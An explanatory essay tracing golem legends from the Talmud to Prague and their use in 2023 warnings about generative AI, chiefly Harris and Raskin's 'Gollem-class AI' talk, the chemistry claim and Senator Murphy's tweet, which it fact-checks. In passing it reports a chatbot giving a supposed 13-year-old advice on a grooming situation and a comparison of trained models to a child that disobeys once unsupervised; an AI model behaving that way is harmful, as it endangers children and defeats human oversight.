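# The golem in public warnings about generative AI, 2023–2026

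## What is a golem, and what had it to do with computers before ChatGPT?

In Jewish legend, a golem is a human shape of clay or earth that a rabbi or mystic brings to life with sacred letters or a name of God. Storytellers have changed it over some fifteen centuries. In some tellings the golem is a failed creation that does not speak, in others it is a household servant, and in the best-known modern ones it guards the Jews of Prague. From 2023 the golem also appeared in public warnings about chatbots such as ChatGPT, and two speakers coined the name "Gollem" for the programs behind these chatbots.

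When someone warns that a chatbot is like a golem, the meaning depends on whether they have in mind a creature that cannot answer a question or a servant that nobody can stop.

### The man who could not answer

The Hebrew word *golem* occurs once in the Bible, in Psalm 139, where it refers to something unformed. The rabbis of the Talmud applied it to Adam's body before he had a soul. Later writers treat a story in the Babylonian Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b), a collection of rabbinic law and lore that took shape by about 600 CE, as the first golem story, although it does not contain the word.

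In the story translated in Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), a rabbi named Rava claims that the righteous could create a world if they wished. He makes a man and sends him to a colleague, Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man, gets no reply, concludes that a fellow scholar made him, and tells him, "Return to your dust!" Nobody gives the man a task, and he does no damage. In the next lines, two other rabbis study a "Book of Creation" every Sabbath eve, use it to create a calf, and eat the calf.

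The silence has attracted most of the commentary. The literary scholar Dauber (2023), in *Three Golems I Have Known*, calls the scene a Talmudic Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a person in conversation. On Dauber's reading, Rava cares about what he is able to make, while Zeira cares about how far it falls short of a human being. (A chatbot does answer, which is awkward for the comparison.)

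Medieval readers connected the "Book of Creation" with *Sefer Yetzirah*, a mostly speculative work about how Hebrew letters underlie the world. Scholars disagree on whether the Talmud's rabbis had the same book. In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, a circle of German Jewish pietists called the Hasidei Ashkenaz based a ritual on *Sefer Yetzirah* and were the first to use "golem" as the fixed name for the creature, according to *Golem*, a Jewish Virtual Library encyclopedia article by the historians of Jewish mysticism Gershom Scholem and Moshe Idel.

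Several sets of instructions for making a golem survive, and Dauber quotes one from a thirteenth-century commentary. The maker kneads a figure from virgin earth, buries it, draws a circle around it and walks around the circle 442 times, reciting one of 221 alphabets on each round. The creature then rises. To destroy it, he walks the other way and recites the same letters backwards, and it sinks back into the ground and dies. According to the Jewish Museum Berlin, the instructions come with a warning that even small errors can have grave consequences. Scholem took the ritual to be symbolic, an ecstatic experience at the end of a course of study. He found no early source in which a golem had any practical benefit, even as a servant.

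The most famous way to stop a golem, erasing a letter from the word on its forehead, is also medieval. *The Golem in the age of artificial intelligence* (Vudka, 2020) retells a legend from the collection *Sefer ha-Gematriot* in which the sage Ben Sira and his companions make a man and write *emet*, "truth", on his forehead. The man begs them never to repeat the experiment. They erase the first letter, aleph, leaving *met*, "dead", and he turns to ashes. The golem is mute in most accounts, but in this early one he can talk.

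### The servant that grew

In the fifteenth century, German Jews began to tell stories of golems that did useful work. The most enduring of these stories is about Elijah, a rabbi of Chelm in Poland, who died in 1583. In *The Golem*, the historian Gelbin (2021) traces the template for today's stories to a letter by Christoph Arnold, a Christian German poet, printed in 1674.

According to the passage in Culture.pl's *On The Trail of the Polish Golem*, Arnold reported that Polish Jews made clay men to do their housework. A golem could not speak but understood orders, and its owners did not let it leave the house. It grew a little every day until it was stronger than its makers, who then grew frightened and rubbed out the letter aleph from the word *emet*, which made it collapse. Rabbi Elijah waited until his golem was too tall for him to reach the letter, so he told it to take off its boots.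 When it bent down, he rubbed out the letter, and the clay fell on him and crushed him.

Elijah's descendants told a gentler version of the story, in which Elijah tears God's name from the golem's forehead because he fears the havoc it might cause, and the golem only scratches his face as it falls. Dauber credits this version to Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi, and Gelbin credits a similar one to Ashkenazi's son, Jacob Emden. Ashkenazi and Emden also discussed whether a golem could count towards the ten men required for public prayer, and both decided that it could not.

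The Chelm story is useful for thinking about machines because the golem's off switch works only while someone can reach it.

Gelbin cautions that the runaway golem came down at least partly through Christian authors, some of them hostile, though people often assume that it grew out of old Yiddish folklore. One of these authors, Johann Jakob Schudt, presented the golem in 1714 as a sign of sorcery and "Kabbalist lies". Jakob Grimm reprinted Arnold's tale in 1808, and the German Romantics then took it up.

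### The golem of Prague

The best-known golem is the one attributed to Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague, known by the Hebrew acronym Maharal, who died in 1609. He was a prolific scholar, but nothing in his writings suggests that he made a golem. Leiman (2010), in *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature*, examined the proofs that some Orthodox writers offer for a historical golem and found no evidence in them from the Maharal's own time. Neither his epitaph nor any Hebrew book from the sixteenth, seventeenth or eighteenth century mentions his making one. Leiman's strongest evidence is a 1780 sermon by Yedidiah Tiah Weil, a rabbi born in Prague, who listed famous golems, including one by an earlier Prague rabbi, Avigdor Kara, and the one from Chelm, but did not include the Maharal's.

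Leiman put the earliest evidence for the Maharal's golem at 1836. *The real new earliest known source in print for the Golem* (2011), a later post by the anonymous blogger at On the Main Line, describes an older source, a footnote in Joseph Seligmann Kohn's picaresque novel *Der jüdische Gil Blas*. The novel appeared in 1834, 225 years after the Maharal's death. Dekel and Gurley (2025), in *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose*, also trace the legend to it. People in Prague may have told the story for some decades before anyone printed it. Scholem thought it had passed from Elijah of Chelm to the Maharal in the second half of the eighteenth century, and Leiman suggests that Kara may have been the original hero.

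In Kohn's footnote the golem is a clay servant. The Maharal animates it by putting a slip of paper with God's name in its mouth, and he takes the slip out at night. One Friday he forgets to remove it. As the congregation sings the psalm that opens the Sabbath, the golem begins to rage and the whole synagogue sways. The rabbi interrupts the service and changes the slip, which ends the trouble. The story has no attackers for the golem to fight off.

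The golem as protector of the Jews came later still. In 1894 the Yiddish writer I. L. Peretz published a short story that, in Posen Library's *The Golem*, opens with the Prague ghetto under attack and the Maharal going out to find a mound of clay. Yudl Rosenberg, a Warsaw rabbi, followed with a book that most scholars date to 1909. He wrote its stories himself but passed them off as an old manuscript by the Maharal's son-in-law. In them the golem helps to defeat blood libels, false charges that Jews murdered Christians for ritual purposes. Rosenberg's book did far more than Peretz's story to spread the idea of the golem as protector. Peretz's story is, however, an exception to the claim in the National Endowment for the Humanities' *Golem Revival* that every golem before Rosenberg's did only domestic work.

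Leiman found no evidence that the Maharal ever stopped a blood libel, with or without a golem, and pointed out that the golem in Rosenberg's book never kills anybody. The image of the golem as a violent guardian owes more to Paul Wegener's 1920 silent film, which combined the wood-chopping servant, the defender of the ghetto and the rampage in one plot.

### The water that would not stop

One household story fits computers better than any of these. In The JC's *The golem has returned but now he's not so super*, the Maharal tells his wife, Pearl, not to use the golem as a servant. In the rush before Passover, she sends it to fetch water for the kitchen anyway. She does not tell it when to stop, so it keeps fetching water and the kitchen floods.

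In programming terms, this is a loop with no exit condition. The Chelm golem is dangerous because it grows stronger than its master. The water-carrier does exactly what Pearl said, without growing stronger or rebelling, but her instruction left out part of what she meant.

The story is hard to date. The English edition of Rosenberg's *The golem and the wondrous deeds of the Maharal of Prague* (2007) has a chapter on how "Yossele the golem" carried water for Passover, so some form of the story was probably in print by 1909. It closely resembles Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), in which an apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. The Jewish Press (2014) repeats a report that Goethe heard about the golem on a visit to the Prague ghetto and based the poem on it. Jewish authors first proposed this origin in the 1840s, and Gelbin treats it as an open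 question. She also notes that the poem became a model for later embellishments of the golem. Borrowing from Goethe looks more likely than the reverse, since his poem is 37 years older than the first known printed mention of any golem belonging to the Maharal.

### Which golem?

These stories give a modern writer three different figures. The mute creature of the Talmud is a flawed copy of a human being, and its story is about what the copy lacks. The protector is a weapon that a community in danger has good reason to build. The servant out of control starts out useful but becomes dangerous because it outgrows its master, he forgets to switch it off, or somebody gives it a careless order.

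Popular retellings usually combine separate golem stories. In Kwiatek's November 2025 column on golems and AI, *What, if not golems?*, the Maharal's golem does chores by day, patrols the ghetto against pogroms by night, and goes on a rampage when the rabbi forgets to deactivate it one Sabbath. The parts of this version first reached print at different times between 1674 and the 1890s, though a reader who knows only this version would take it for a single old legend. Writers who want to warn about technology can use whichever part suits their argument.

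### Golems and computers

People compared machines with golems long before chatbots existed. The Czech playwright Karel Čapek, whose *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", called his robot "the Golem made flesh by mass production", in a phrase Gelbin quotes. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, published *God and Golem, Inc.* in 1964. He worried that machines that learn might get the better of their makers in ways the makers had not foreseen. He called such a machine "the modern counterpart of the Golem of the Rabbi of Prague", in a phrase quoted by Vudka. In June 1965 Scholem spoke at the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, where a new computer had been named Golem Aleph at his suggestion. According to the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot*, he ended with a request to the golem and its creator: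 "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world". In 1984 the novelist Isaac Bashevis Singer asked in The New York Times, "What are the computers and robots of our time if not golems?"

Vudka's paper, published two years before ChatGPT's release, is the fullest of these comparisons. He treats the golem as one of the earliest prototypes of AI and sees the letters that start and stop it as close to computer code. He also argues that stories about AI can shape engineering and policy as well as the public mood. This is plausible, but he supports it by citing other theorists and does not trace any particular decision to a golem story. He writes that in most stories the golem becomes independent of its masters and wreaks havoc, which is fair for the modern versions but does not describe Rava's silent man or the clay figures of the medieval ritual.

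### The arrival of ChatGPT

The programs that set off the warnings of 2023 are large language models. To build one, engineers have a program repeatedly guess what comes next in vast amounts of text. After each guess, an automatic procedure adjusts the program's billions of internal numbers to make the right continuation slightly more likely. The finished model writes by predicting a word or part of a word, adding it to the text, and predicting again. Further training on examples of good answers turns it into a chatbot that replies to a question instead of continuing it. No programmer writes the rules by which it composes a sentence, and its makers cannot simply tell from the numbers why it produced one sentence and not another. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Kwiatek recalls, a specialists' technology became a topic of discussion around the world. Millions of people were using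 something that conversed like a person but was not one. They probably wanted an image for it because the accurate description, a next-word predictor with billions of adjustable numbers, gave them little idea of what to expect. The golem was an obvious candidate because it was an artificial man, made with letters, who acted on spoken orders, and writers had been applying the image to computers for almost sixty years. In March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, two speakers in San Francisco called the new systems "Gollem-class AIs".

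## What did the speakers who coined "Gollem-class AI" mean by it?

The speakers were Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit known for its criticism of social media. In their talk of 9 March 2023, "The A.I. Dilemma", they used "Gollem" to mean a program with abilities that its makers had not planned and could not explain. They immediately added that they were not claiming it had goals of its own, but later in the talk they several times spoke as though it did.

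### The talk and its argument

Harris and Raskin had reached a mass audience with *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary on the harms of social media. Harris later told the podcaster Sam Harris (transcript by The Singju Post) that he and Raskin interviewed "the top 100 people in AI" in January 2023 and turned what they heard into a presentation. According to the Center for Humane Technology's podcast page for *The AI Dilemma* (2023), they showed the slides to heads of institutions and major media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco.

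The version of the talk that spread comes from an event in San Francisco, which the YouTube description of Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) calls a private gathering of "leading technologists and decision-makers". Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, introduced the speakers. Five days after the event, OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the model behind ChatGPT. The Center released a podcast on 24 March and the video on 5 April. Boing Boing's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) recommended the talk on 31 March but warned that parts of it were already out of date because of later events.

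Harris and Raskin built their argument on three rules: inventing a technology uncovers a new class of responsibility; if the technology confers power, it starts a race; and if the racers do not coordinate, the race ends in tragedy. Raskin's example of a new responsibility was privacy, which became a legal right in America only after mass-produced cameras came on sale.

They then applied the rules to social media, which they called humanity's "first contact" with AI because software picks the next post or video for each user. Its engineers wanted only to maximise engagement. Harris said that "humanity lost", and that the result was addiction, polarisation, fake news and a breakdown of democracy. He thought governments found the platforms hard to regulate because elections, journalism and teenagers' social lives already depended on them by the time people saw the damage. Generative models,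 which produce text, images and sound, were the "second contact", and Harris and Raskin wanted people to act before society came to depend on them in the same way.

The speakers asked companies to slow the public release of large language models, though research could continue. Citizens then had to show that a product was dangerous, and the speakers wanted its makers to have to show that it was safe instead.

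None of this needs a machine with intentions. In their examples of harm, people do the harming: a scammer clones a child's voice from three seconds of audio, or a campaign floods an election with synthetic messages. Harris and Raskin also said that they had not come to discuss "the AGI apocalypse", in which a program smarter than people improves itself and then grants somebody's careless wish with fatal results. (They did call it a real concern, and near the start they cited a survey figure on human extinction.)

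### How they made the name

Harris told the audience that AI was hard to think about because it lacked "grounding metaphors". He also thought the term "AI" misled people, because they associated it with failures such as Siri, Apple's voice assistant, playing the Beatles when asked to set a timer. The engine underneath had changed, he said, but "we still have this word we call AI".

Raskin said that when he was at college, computer vision, speech recognition and image generation were separate disciplines, with their own textbooks and even their own buildings, and a specialist in one could hardly read papers from another. Harris added that researchers in each field might gain two or three per cent at a time, and only in their own area. Raskin traced the change to the transformer, a neural network design that engineers at Google introduced in 2017. It learns by predicting the missing or next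 piece of a sequence, and the pieces can be words, patches of an image or tiny units of sound. Raskin counted computer code, brain scans and DNA as languages too. Once everyone works on the same kind of program, he said, an advance in one part of AI becomes an advance in every part.

Raskin said the merged field was so new that "it doesn't actually even have a unified name", so he gave it one. He called the systems generative large language multimodal models, or GLLMM, which he pronounced "Gollem". "Multimodal" means that they handle text, images and sound. The double l comes from "large language".

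Raskin overstated the need for a new name. He had said "generative models" a few minutes earlier, and later in the talk he called one of Facebook's systems a "foundation model", an existing term for a general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks. "Generative large language multi-modal model" was not a common phrase, so he and Harris probably started with the golem and then made up a phrase to fit the name. The word "multimodal" described GPT-4, which OpenAI trained on images as well as text, better than it described the text-only ChatGPT that the audience knew.

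The new name competed with "stochastic parrot", a critical term for language models that describes them as stringing words together by probability, without meaning. Raskin said that this "really minimizes it", and he wanted a word that allowed for more than statistics. As evidence, he cited a picture that an image generator had made from the words "Google soup". It showed a plastic mascot melting in a bowl of soup, with its yellow matching the yellow of the corn. The AI, he said, "knows that plastic melts in soup". The golem is an odd replacement for the parrot, though, because most golems cannot speak.

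### One minute of folklore

Raskin supplied the acronym, and Harris supplied the legend, saying that in Jewish folklore inanimate objects "suddenly gain their own capacities", including "an emergent capacity that you didn't bake into the inanimate clay". AI researchers use "emergent" for a skill that appears in larger models and was absent in smaller ones, so Harris was describing the golem in machine-learning terms. He added that he was "not saying that they're agentic", by which he meant that the models did not act in the world by themselves or have minds and goals of their own. He was saying only that an inanimate thing suddenly had certain abilities.

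According to timestamps that one viewer posted under the video, the naming and its explanation run from 17:09 to 18:12, about a minute of a talk that lasted more than an hour, and Harris said little about the legend. In the stories, a rabbi kneads the clay and recites over it, knowing what he is trying to do. The clay does not come to life suddenly or unaided. The golem that best fits Harris's description is the one from Chelm, which grew a little every day until its maker could no longer reach its forehead. The Talmud's silent man fits worst, because Rabbi Zeira notices that he lacks the ability to speak.

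Harris didn't explain why anyone would make a golem. Dauber, writing in Sapir, reads every golem story as a story of humans imitating divine creation. The Washington Examiner's *What we can learn about AI from Jewish myth* describes the golem as designed by people to protect embattled Jewish communities. That motive would have complicated the warning, because it gives the maker a good reason to go ahead. Harris and Raskin acknowledged that AI had benefits, including medical discoveries and a Spanish tutor that Raskin had made with ChatGPT in 15 minutes, but they never connected these benefits with the golem.

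They also left out the letters that start and stop a golem. In Kriss's partly invented version in *The Cacophony*, Rabbi Loew rubs out the aleph in tears after the golem has broken down houses and crushed the people inside. Harris and Raskin offered no similar way to stop an AI model, and deleting one copy does not help once strangers have others. They told the audience that Facebook had released a model to researchers and that somebody had leaked it onto the internet within days.

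People bring a golem to life by arranging letters, and this image would also have suited the speakers' argument about language, but neither of them used it. They had just explained that AI now treats everything as language. A little later, Raskin passed on the historian Yuval Noah Harari's idea that laws, nations and religions all depend on language, so a machine that can produce persuasive stories could affect human society at a weak point.

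### Where the wording drifts

After coining the name, Harris and Raskin used it about ten more times. They often used it as a plain label for the AI systems and described companies as the ones acting. They said a handful of companies were pushing "Gollem class AIs" into the world as fast as possible, and that Facebook had "released their gollem". This wording is consistent with the disclaimer, and it is closer to the legend than Harris's own summary was, because the Gollem has an owner who must answer for it. Raskin took up a proposal along these lines, saying that a company that releases a model should pay for the damage, as parents pay when their child breaks something in a supermarket.

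The speakers described the chemistry example in two ways. One said that gollems had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry", and that ChatGPT was now better at it than many programs built for the purpose. The other said that the knowledge "was just in the model" and that people found it after the release. (The only transcript with speaker labels gives Raskin two turns in a row shortly before this, so we can't be sure which man said which line.) The second wording fits the disclaimer, because it describes an ability that training had produced and nobody had tested for. The first instead portrays the Gollem as studying in secret, and "silently" suggests that it could have told someone. The first version spread more widely. Senator Chris Murphy repeated it in a tweet, and researchers disputed it.

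Next, Raskin said that Gollem-class AIs "can make themselves stronger", and asked, "How do you feed your gollem if you run out of data?" He was describing a training method in which a model writes new text, a test shows which of that text improves the model's score, the model trains on the useful part, and the cycle repeats. Raskin credited "this group of researchers" with working it out, which puts people in charge of the loop. When Harris explained the method again, he spoke in the first person as the program, describing the data "that I generate for myself" and what "makes me better at passing this test".

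Raskin's second example was a model that could make a quarter of the code it worked on 2.5 times faster. He cautioned that it "hasn't yet fully been applied to itself", but moments later described it as AI "making itself stronger".

The idea of feeding doesn't come from the golem stories, in which golems don't need to be fed. The speakers followed the question with a comic film clip in which something demands "feed me now" (the dialogue is that of the man-eating plant in *Little Shop of Horrors*). The audience laughed at the clip a minute or two after hearing an account of training data.

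The clearest change of wording concerns Snapchat, which had just added a chatbot to its app. Raskin had posed as a 13-year-old and told the chatbot about a romantic trip with a man 18 years older. It replied that the trip sounded like fun and, when he asked about having sex for the first time, suggested candles or music. Raskin first described this as an AI "happily" giving advice to a child whom an adult was grooming. Minutes later he said that Snapchat could not get its gollem "to not be persuaded into grooming a child". He had first described a chatbot that failed to recognise the man as a groomer, and was now describing one that did the grooming itself.

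Most of these lines can be read charitably. Engineers often say that a model "learns" or "improves itself" without meaning that it wants anything, and a room of technologists could have understood the speakers the same way. The speakers also repeated their disclaimer once. In a passage on theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else is thinking, one of them mentioned Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist whose strange conversation with a Microsoft chatbot had been in the news. The speaker said the chatbot was making "strategic comments" to Roose but was not "agentically doing all this stuff". In the same sentence, the speaker went on to describe what the models are "imagining that you might be thinking".

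Wildermuth (2023), in *The Mysteria, 7*, credited Harris and Raskin with generally avoiding the overt personification common among AI engineers. He contrasted them with Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who a month later called AI a child in need of collective upbringing. But he criticized them for calling the engineers "researchers" and new abilities "discoveries", as if AI were a species someone had found rather than something companies build. He overstated his case by calling AI just a long string of code that humans write, since nobody writes a model's billions of internal numbers by hand. Still, his point also applies to Harris's one-minute account of the golem, which leaves out the rabbi who makes it.

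### Monsters, bombs and a nine-year-old

The hour-long talk used many images besides the Gollem, and some of them weakened Harris's disclaimer. About eight minutes before he made it, he had shown the benefits of social media as a friendly face with a monster behind it. According to jd2504 (2023), in *GPTs and other gollems*, this monster's motto was "MAXIMIZE ENGAGEMENT!" A second monster stood behind the new language models, with the motto "INCREASE MY CAPABILITIES AND ENTANGLE MYSELF WITH SOCIETY!" Jarche (2023), a blogger on workplace learning, recorded almost the same words in his notes on the video.

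A monster that says "my" and "myself" has goals, and jd2504 objected that language models have none of this kind. The software behind a social media feed optimizes for engagement, measured in likes and viewing time, and a language model has no equivalent. The objection seems right about the slide. Training does give a language model objectives, first to predict text and then to produce answers that people rate highly, but neither is a plan to entangle itself with anybody. Harris more or less agreed later in the talk, when he said that second-contact AI was "not even optimizing for anything particularly". By his account, companies racing each other for users were doing the entangling.

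The slide resembled a joke already circulating among people who followed AI. Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face (Artificial Intelligence)* traces it to a Twitter post of 30 December 2022 that depicts a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, and its training in polite behaviour as a smiley-face mask. It is unclear whether Harris and Raskin borrowed from the joke, but some of the technologists in the room would have recognised the image.

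Harris and Raskin used the word "Gollem" to convey that AI can gain unexpected abilities, even without a will of its own. The clearest illustration is Harris's response to people who liken AI to electricity. He said that more current does not "pop out some other emergent intelligence". Larger models, however, had gained abilities that smaller ones lacked. Raskin's examples were arithmetic and answering questions in Persian after training to answer them only in English. Whether such abilities really arrive suddenly is disputed.

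Harris used the nuclear comparison for a different purpose, as a precedent for coordination, which the golem could not provide. He asked the audience to imagine a call from Robert Oppenheimer in 1944, with news of a dangerous project and a plea for outside help. Near the end he returned to the bomb for encouragement, because governments had signed test-ban treaties and only nine countries had nuclear weapons. He called releasing AI to the public "above ground testing of AI", which people could agree to stop. Unlike the Gollem, however, the bomb did not surprise its makers, since they meant it to explode. Raskin joined the two ideas in a slogan, that nukes don't make stronger nukes but AI makes stronger AI, and he used a version of it in a later interview, Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*.

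The speakers strayed furthest from the disclaimer when they described how developers make chatbots behave. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the answers that score well. One speaker compared this to training a dog with a clicker and bopping it on the nose when it gets something wrong. He then replaced the dog with a nine-year-old child, because he had just claimed that GPT had almost reached a nine-year-old's level of strategy. "As soon as you leave the room," he said, the child will stop doing what you ask, and "that's the same thing here". A child who behaves only under supervision has a mind and goals, which Harris had said a Gollem did not have.

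### The disclaimer in other people's hands

The video soon reached people with less background than the first audience, and some of them passed the talk on in their own words. An edited transcript of Harris and Raskin's *The Ai Dilemma* keeps the references to clay and emergent capacities but leaves out the sentence about not being agentic. In it, the gollems have "suddenly" taught themselves chemistry, where the labelled transcript has "silently". The coinage depends on a double l that can't be heard, and the editor spelled the name as GLLMM, Gollem, Golem and, once, Gollum, like the creature in *The Lord of the Rings*.

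Jarche wrote in his notes that the talk had shaken his understanding of machine learning, and listed among its points that "Gollems already create new capabilities for themselves without human input." Harris and Raskin had not quite said this. In their example, researchers devised the loop in which a model trains on its own text. A reader picked out Jarche's line in the comments, added that nobody knows what the new capabilities are or has the means to find out, and called it "very scary".

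The Center itself gave the name little emphasis. Its takeaways on the podcast page cover the extinction survey, the two contacts, the missing guardrails and the failings of the press, but do not mention gollems.

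## Were the claims made about "gollems" true, and who believed them?

Harris and Raskin made three claims about Gollems that can be checked against research: that the models had taught themselves chemistry, that larger models suddenly gain abilities nobody planned, and that AI makes stronger AI. The chemistry claim was false. The jumps in ability look much less sudden when researchers score the tests differently. The claim that AI makes stronger AI was premature in March 2023 but better describes AI companies in 2026.

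The chemistry claim is the easiest to trace because it has a named source and a United States senator repeated it to more than a million followers less than three weeks after the talk.

### The chemistry experiment

The video's YouTube page lists its sources. For chemistry, the speakers cited *Is GPT-3 all you need for low-data discovery in chemistry?*, a preprint (a paper posted before peer review) by Jablonka and colleagues. The researchers later published a revised version in a journal as *Leveraging large language models for predictive chemistry*. They used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020 and a forerunner of the one behind ChatGPT.

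Chemists often want to know a property of a substance before they make it, such as whether a possible drug will dissolve in water. They may have measurements for only a few dozen or a few hundred similar substances. They usually predict the property with a specialised machine-learning program that incorporates chemical knowledge and takes expertise to build. Jablonka's team wanted to see whether a general language model could make the same predictions.

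They wrote each known measurement as a question with its correct answer. Then they fine-tuned GPT-3 on these pairs, which means they trained the finished model further so that its answers moved towards the correct ones. Finally, they tested it on other substances. The questions could contain very little information. For alloys, according to the supplement to *Leveraging large language models for predictive chemistry*, the model got only a composition such as "Ag0.05Zr0.95", which is 5 per cent silver and 95 per cent zirconium.

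The team picked problems for which specialised programs already existed, so they could compare the results. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict which wavelengths of light certain molecules absorb, how well drug-like molecules dissolve, which alloys form a single solid phase, and how much product two well-known types of reaction yield. The fine-tuned model did about as well as the specialised programs and sometimes better, especially when there were few examples to learn from. The later review *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* notes that, on the alloys, the model reached comparable accuracy with fewer training examples. The team could also ask for a molecule with a given property. One run of fine-tuning on the smallest version of GPT-3 cost about a twentieth of a cent, and the whole study cost less than $7,000.

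The results are impressive, but "research-grade chemistry" overstates them. Many of the tests asked the model to sort substances into two or more classes. *Fine-tuning GPT-3 for machine learning electronic and functional properties of organic molecules* describes a similar experiment. It also found the model accurate, but limited its conclusion to "relatively coarse-grained classification tasks".

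### How much of it was fine-tuning?

Nearly all the main results come from fine-tuned models, and they depended on how the fine-tuning was done. When the team went through the examples only a few times and adjusted the model only slightly each time, the model could do worse than random guessing. This may be partly because a model has to learn the format of the questions before it can learn anything else. The largest of the four versions of GPT-3 was not consistently the best, which does not fit well with the talk, where Harris and Raskin presented chemistry as one of the abilities that appear as models grow.

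One of the team's side experiments gives a rough idea of how much GPT-3's prior knowledge of chemistry contributed. They replaced the chemical notation for the light-absorbing molecules with arbitrary numbers, so the model could no longer connect them to chemistry in its training text. Accuracy tended to fall, but only by a few percentage points. On that task, at least, most of the model's skill seems to have come from patterns in the examples the chemists supplied.

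In another experiment, the team put the examples and their correct answers into the prompt instead of fine-tuning the models. On the same molecules, this method matched or beat a standard statistical technique. It can use fewer examples than fine-tuning, because a prompt can hold only so much text. The result is a point in the speakers' favour, since it shows that a model can learn a chemistry task without any change to its internal numbers. But people again chose the problem and supplied the data and the right answers, so "taught themselves" does not describe either method.

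Harris and Raskin had some excuse. In the preprint's abstract, Jablonka and colleagues wrote that language models could solve chemistry tasks "by simply prompting them with chemical questions in natural language", and did not mention fine-tuning. Anyone who read only the abstract in March 2023 could reasonably have thought that GPT-3 could answer such questions without further training. By October 2023, in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Predictive Chemistry* (2023), the team had replaced "prompting" with "fine-tuning". But an earlier version, written for a workshop in 2022, had already used the right word. In *Is GPT-3 All You Need for Machine Learning for Chemistry?*, Jablonka and colleagues (2022) described fine-tuning the model "on only a few data points". The finding was therefore some months old when Harris and Raskin told their audience that it dated from "last week".

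The excuse does not cover their other claims. They credited the chemistry to ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's users did not have the chemists' fine-tuned copies of GPT-3. In The Singju Post's transcript, the speaker then says that ChatGPT had given more than 100 million people the ability to make nerve gas from hardware-store supplies. None of the problems in the chemists' paper involved making a poison or planning any synthesis. Whether a chatbot could help a poisoner is a serious question, but the paper has no bearing on it. The researchers' follow-up study, *Assessment of fine-tuned large language models for real-world chemistry and material science applications*, begins by stating that the current models had "limited chemical knowledge".

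The preprint contained a true story that would have suited the talk. OpenAI had not designed GPT-3 to predict the properties of alloys, but a handful of chemists turned it into a decent predictor for very little money, and even they called the result surprising. This supports the speakers' view that a company cannot list in advance everything people will be able to do with its model, but not the idea of a Gollem studying in secret.

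### The senator's tweet

On 26 March 2023, Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, tweeted that ChatGPT had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry". He wrote that nobody had programmed it to do so and that the knowledge "wasn't built into the model". He said ChatGPT "decided to teach itself, then made its knowledge available to anyone who asked", and ended the tweet with "Something is coming. We aren't ready."

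The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren't Ready for the AI Boom* cited an unnamed source "with close knowledge of the situation", who said that Murphy got this from Harris and Raskin's presentation. The wording makes that easy to believe, but the video was not on YouTube until 5 April, ten days after the tweet, so Murphy must have come across the talk some other way. The Center for Humane Technology had released the audio as a podcast on 24 March, two days before he tweeted, and had also shown the slides to heads of institutions in Washington. The source did not say which route was involved, and Murphy could have heard the podcast, attended a briefing, or got the gist from someone who had done either.

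Murphy dropped the word "Gollem", and with it Harris's disclaimer that the models had no minds or goals of their own. He also added the claim that a model had decided to learn chemistry. Neither speaker had said this, and one had said that the knowledge "was just in the model", which is the opposite of what Murphy wrote. The chemists had trained a model, but the speakers said that the model had trained itself, and Murphy's tweet said that it had decided to do so and then shared what it had learned.

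AI researchers replied within hours. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Murphy that his description was "dangerously misinformed" and that "Every sentence is incorrect." Grady Booch, a software engineer who helped create a standard notation for designing programs, wrote, "That is simply not true." Mitchell told The Daily Beast that people train ChatGPT on text they give it, and that it "doesn't decide anything". In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, she added that the training text included plenty of chemistry, so it was wrong to say that chemistry wasn't built in.

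Mitchell was right about the most important sentences, those about teaching and deciding, but "every sentence" was a slight exaggeration. Nobody programmed ChatGPT with rules of chemistry, and "We aren't ready" is an opinion that many of Murphy's critics shared. Mitchell later wished the reply had been more polite. The Daily Beast also made small mistakes. It referred to a "GPT-3.4", which did not exist, and compared ChatGPT to the predictive text on a phone, which explains how it produces words but gives a poor idea of what it can do.

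Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had advised the Biden White House on AI, went further. He told VentureBeat that the episode was "disinformation" and part of "an organized campaign of fear-mongering", which he thought distracted from harm that automated systems were already doing. He gave the example of the tax authorities auditing Black taxpayers at three times the rate of white ones. He did not accuse Murphy, whom he considered "genuinely concerned". He said he didn't know who was behind the campaign, but he mentioned "a show-and-tell in D.C. and San Francisco with deep fakes", which sounds very like Harris and Raskin's presentation.

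Harris and Raskin were certainly organised. They had taken their slides to powerful people in three cities, and under the video they asked viewers to call their political representatives. But disinformation means spreading something one knows to be false, and Venkatasubramanian offered no evidence that they had done so. They published their sources, including the preprint with the misleading abstract, and carelessness is enough to explain the chemistry claim.

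### "Shorthand"

Murphy answered his critics the same night. He wrote that it was "easy and fun to terminology shame policymakers on tech", that he knew AI does not learn like a human, and that he was "using shorthand". He said he was not talking about AI going rogue. He also accused the critics of trying to "bully policymakers away from regulating new technology" by ridiculing anyone who did not use the industry's terms. He insisted that his premise was right. He said that handing so many human functions to AI could be disastrous, and that the country was not having a proper conversation about it.

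The shorthand defence would hold if the long version led to the same conclusion. Engineers say that a model "learns", and nothing important changes when they explain what they mean. If Murphy had spelled out his tweet, he would have said that a company trained a program on text that included chemistry, and that some chemists then trained another version to classify molecules. Few people would conclude from that that something was coming. The premise he fell back on may well be correct, but it has nothing to do with chemistry, and he could have stated it without the story.

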